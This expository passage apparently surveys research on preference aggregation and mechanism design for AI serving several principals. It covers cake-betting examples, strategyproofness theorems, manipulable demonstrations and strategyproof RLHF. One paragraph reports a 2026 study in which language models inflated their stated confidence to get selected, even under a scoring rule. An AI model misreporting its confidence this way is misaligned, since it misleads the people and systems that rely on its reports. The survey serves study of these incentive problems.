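|---|---|---|
| Alice honestly reports 90% | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each person does better by reporting 50 per cent, whatever the other does. If both do so, the robot splits every cake and they lose the benefit of the bet. If the robot splits the cake whenever two options tie, any two reports that differ enough for it to choose the bet also give at least one person a reason to claim to be less sure.

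Critch assumes that the principals know each other's priors, so Bob would know that Alice was lying. The robot could ask each of them for both priors and split the cake if their answers differed. Alice's lie would then reduce her expected utility from 27 to 20. This remedy depends on the principals knowing each other's priors precisely, which is unlikely if they have just met.

### What mechanism design offers

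Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with private information produce good results while pursuing their own interests. People's behaviour under a rule is an equilibrium if nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. According to the revelation principle, one of the field's basic tools, the results of any equilibrium under any rule can also be achieved by a rule that asks people to report their private information and makes honesty an equilibrium.

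For example, if Alice and Bob would both end up reporting 50 per cent, the robot could promise to replace their true figures with 50 per cent before dividing the cake, so that neither has a reason to lie. A designer therefore only needs to examine rules that give people no reason to lie, because if none of them can achieve a result, no other rule can either. But honesty doesn't improve the result here, since Alice and Bob still get 20 each, not 27.

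As a starting point, Critch recommends the existing literature, including a 1983 paper by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. It considers a seller with one item and a single buyer, each of whom knows only what the item is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule for trading can meet all of these requirements:

- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
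- Neither person expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in money.
- The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that both people know how likely each possible value is, and that the ranges of possible values overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile. It also assumes that both people care only about their expected gain in money. In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Even the best rule completes a trade only if the item is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gains.

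Some of these conditions fit two states negotiating over a shared machine, since either can abandon the talks and nobody is likely to pay them to be honest. But the proof requires shared probabilities, and Critch's principals may disagree about anything, including how likely the other is to be bluffing. Payments are also more complicated when people disagree about the future, because a payment that depends on the colour of the cake is another bet.

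The theorem also assumes that learning what the buyer knows would not change what the item is worth to the seller. This assumption holds for beliefs if Alice and Bob just have different priors, since neither would revise their forecast after hearing the other's. It fails if Bob has seen the cake through the baker's window, because his honest report would then change what the bet is worth to Alice. The impossibility proof therefore doesn't apply to beliefs without changes, though an honest and efficient rule may still not exist.

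### When beliefs are private too

Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, study rules that ask people for both their probabilities and their utilities. They look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting either, whatever the others report. This requirement is stronger than making honesty an equilibrium, but it means the designer needs no assumptions about what people believe about each other. They also require the rule to choose a plan whenever it is everyone's favourite.

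They prove that such a rule must give somebody their favourite outcome in every state of the world. In their example, a city council is choosing an airport site. Ann values site a at 1, site b at 0.99 and site c at 0, while Bob values c at 1, b at 0.99 and a at 0. No rule of this kind can choose b, even though both like it almost as much as their favourite.

The rule can still use people's beliefs to decide who gets their way in which state. Three basic versions would apply to the cake as follows:

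- Alice decides what happens to a red cake and Bob decides what happens to a green one, whatever they believe.
- Alice decides for whichever colour she thinks is more likely, and Bob decides for the other.
- Alice starts with red and Bob with green, and they swap if both would prefer to.

All three settle the bet and give Alice and Bob 27 each without any lying. But none of the three can split the cake, even if Alice and Bob both think the colours are equally likely and would prefer the 20 from half a cake to the 15 from an even chance of a whole one.

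Because the robot already knows that Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, it can instead split the cake unless both agree to the bet. Neither gains by lying about whether they want the bet, so they again get 27 each. However, this rule misses better outcomes when their beliefs are less neatly opposed. If Bob thinks the colours are equally likely, he will refuse the bet and each will get 20. Both would prefer a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the bet and a 60 per cent chance of a policy that splits a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. This lottery would be worth 21.6 to Alice and 21 to Bob, but to find it the robot would need to know how sure each of them is about the cake's colour.

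Bahel and Sprumont show that any strategyproof rule that is always Pareto optimal according to people's own beliefs must be a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite plan always wins. Under the conditions of their theorem, Critch's rule can therefore be strategyproof only if one principal has all the weight.

The theorem applies when there are at least three outcomes, people cannot pay each other, and the rule must handle every combination of beliefs and utilities. It also requires that any outcome can occur in any state. The robot meets this condition because it sees the cake before dividing it, but insurance doesn't, because nobody can pay the premium only in years when there is a flood.

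Beliefs become even less useful if the options differ from state to state. Suppose sites a, b and c are available in a dry year and a, b and d in a wet one. Ann likes d best, then b, then a, then c, and Bob's favourite is b. Ann chooses the site for the kind of year she says is more likely, and Bob chooses for the other. If she honestly says dry, she and Bob both choose b. If she lies and says wet, she gets d in a wet year, and Bob still chooses b for a dry one. To prevent such lies, the rule may use only beliefs about states that offer the same options. If every state offers a different set, a strategyproof rule must ignore beliefs when it decides who controls what.

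### Watching instead of asking

A machine could watch what people do instead of asking them questions, but people can also change their behaviour to influence what it learns. This helps in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the person and the robot share a goal. The person who made one paperclip and one staple was teaching the robot and had no reason to mislead it. But a robot that serves several people pursues some combination of their goals, so each person may try to shift that combination towards their own goals.

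*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) shows that one person's incentive to mislead a robot can depend on what another person values. In its example, two people each showed the robot a route on a small grid with three kinds of terrain, and the robot inferred a single reward function from both routes. The second person valued the three kinds at 0.9, 1 and 0. She did best by taking the route she would have taken anyway when the first person cared only about the first kind, but did better with a different route when the first person cared only about the third. A robot therefore can't correct for such behaviour without considering who else is taking part.

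A longer paper from the same year, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), describes how to quickly calculate a misleading demonstration. The demonstration exploits a method that makes the robot's behaviour match the average of what people demonstrated. Suppose Alice wants a robot to spend 60 per cent of its time gardening and the rest cleaning, while Bob wants 20 per cent gardening. If both demonstrate what they want, the robot will garden 40 per cent of the time. But if Alice gardens all day, the average rises to the 60 per cent she wants. Bob can respond by never gardening, which brings the average down to 50 per cent, and the robot won't have learned how much gardening either of them wants.

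Fickinger and colleagues also use a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard to show that, when demonstrations have no other consequences, the only rules nobody can manipulate are lotteries over two unattractive kinds of rule. One kind allows only two possible results, and the other lets a single person choose from a fixed menu.

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from work that matters to the person doing it. If Alice hates gardening all day, she suffers from her own exaggeration. Let β be how much a person cares about the results of her own demonstration compared with those of the robot's later behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, no rule can be manipulated. For a single choice, this is because acting against her real preferences loses her at least β, and the robot can add at most M.

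Smaller values of β also reduce the incentive to misreport. When three voters choose between three options by plurality vote, raising β from 0 to 1 reduces the share of possible preferences that give a voter reason to act strategically from a third to a ninth. But in the paper's grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100. This is a serious limitation, because people usually want a machine to do far more work than they did to train it. In the paperclip example, the person made one item of each kind and the robot then made fifty of each.

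These papers assume that only rewards are private, but the same idea could apply to beliefs. Suppose the robot infers Alice's prior from whether she accepts an even-odds bet on a red cake, and takes a refusal to mean that she is only 50 per cent sure. If she is actually 90 per cent sure, accepting at a stake of 1 is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to her, but refusing gains her 2 when the robot divides the cake. She will bet honestly only if the stake is above 2.5.

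A scoring rule would also have to be expensive. Under the quadratic rule, a false report reduces her expected payment by the maximum payment multiplied by the square of the error. She only has to report 55 per cent, an error of 0.35, to gain her 2 units, so the maximum payment must be worth more than 2/0.35², or about 16 units, to deter her. That is over half the value of the whole cake, and the rule works only if a payment is worth the same to her whatever colour the cake is.

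*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar conflict in language models. The researchers fixed each model's answer and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being among the most confident, reported confidence rose by 0.218, and 95.8 per cent of eligible models moved past the cutoff for selection. Adding a payment based on the Brier score, a form of the quadratic rule, reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still moved past the cutoff. People may respond differently, but the experiment shows that a proper scoring rule can fail to prevent misreporting when selection also depends on the reports.

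### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the judgements of many people, so those people have similar incentives to exaggerate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two labellers, one who cares only about how detailed an answer is and another who cares only about how polite it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for politeness.

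If both labellers are honest, A's total utility is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the system chooses A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B. Her actual utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other labeller's falls to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can make a leading method perform almost arbitrarily badly.

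They also prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labellers no incentive to misreport, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of labellers. With ten labellers, the limit is a tenth. Their proof treats RLHF as a form of voting, where a strategyproof system must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options.

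The paper gets around this result by using a median. Suppose a third person, Carol, wants the robot to spend 30 per cent of its time gardening. The median of 20, 30 and 60 is 30, and it stays at 30 if Alice claims to want 100 instead of 60. The paper's method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and plans for the worst case to allow for errors in the estimates. It requires that the system can adjust each feature independently.

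Because the estimates are imperfect, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The upper bound on what a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the bound. The upper bound on lost welfare is roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

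Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. Each person's estimated preferences count only as a vote for one of two answers to each question. In one version, called a random dictatorship, the system picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. A single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes.

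If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that would badly harm the hundredth, a random dictatorship gives that answer 99 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit. However, they found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and preferences between chatbot answers, because none of these datasets contained a small group with such strong opposing preferences. Some people were still worse off than if the system had answered at random.

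Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everybody's labels, becomes strategyproof if labellers are perfectly consistent and the training questions match those the system later receives. The result also depends on the system giving each answer about as often as people vote for it. It is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' findings because the methods they showed to be manipulable estimate each person's rewards separately, so exaggerated preferences count for more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites work showing that labellers can have reasons to misreport when pooled feedback acts as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points according to their rank.

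Neither paper covers misreported priors. In both, the labellers' private information is about how much they like different answers. There appears to be no method that learns both priors and rewards from feedback while discouraging lies about either. The mathematics used for rewards could partly be adapted to priors, because a lie about Alice's beliefs can change her reported ranking of policies exactly as a lie about how much she values cake of each colour would. A method that could handle exaggerated utilities that vary with the colour would therefore also handle her false report of 50 per cent.

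But the usual feedback wouldn't provide the necessary data, because a labeller who compares two ways of dividing a red cake reveals nothing about how likely she thinks a red cake is. The robot would have to ask Alice to compare whole policies, such as settling the bet or splitting every cake, and she can gain in those comparisons by pretending to be less sure than she is.
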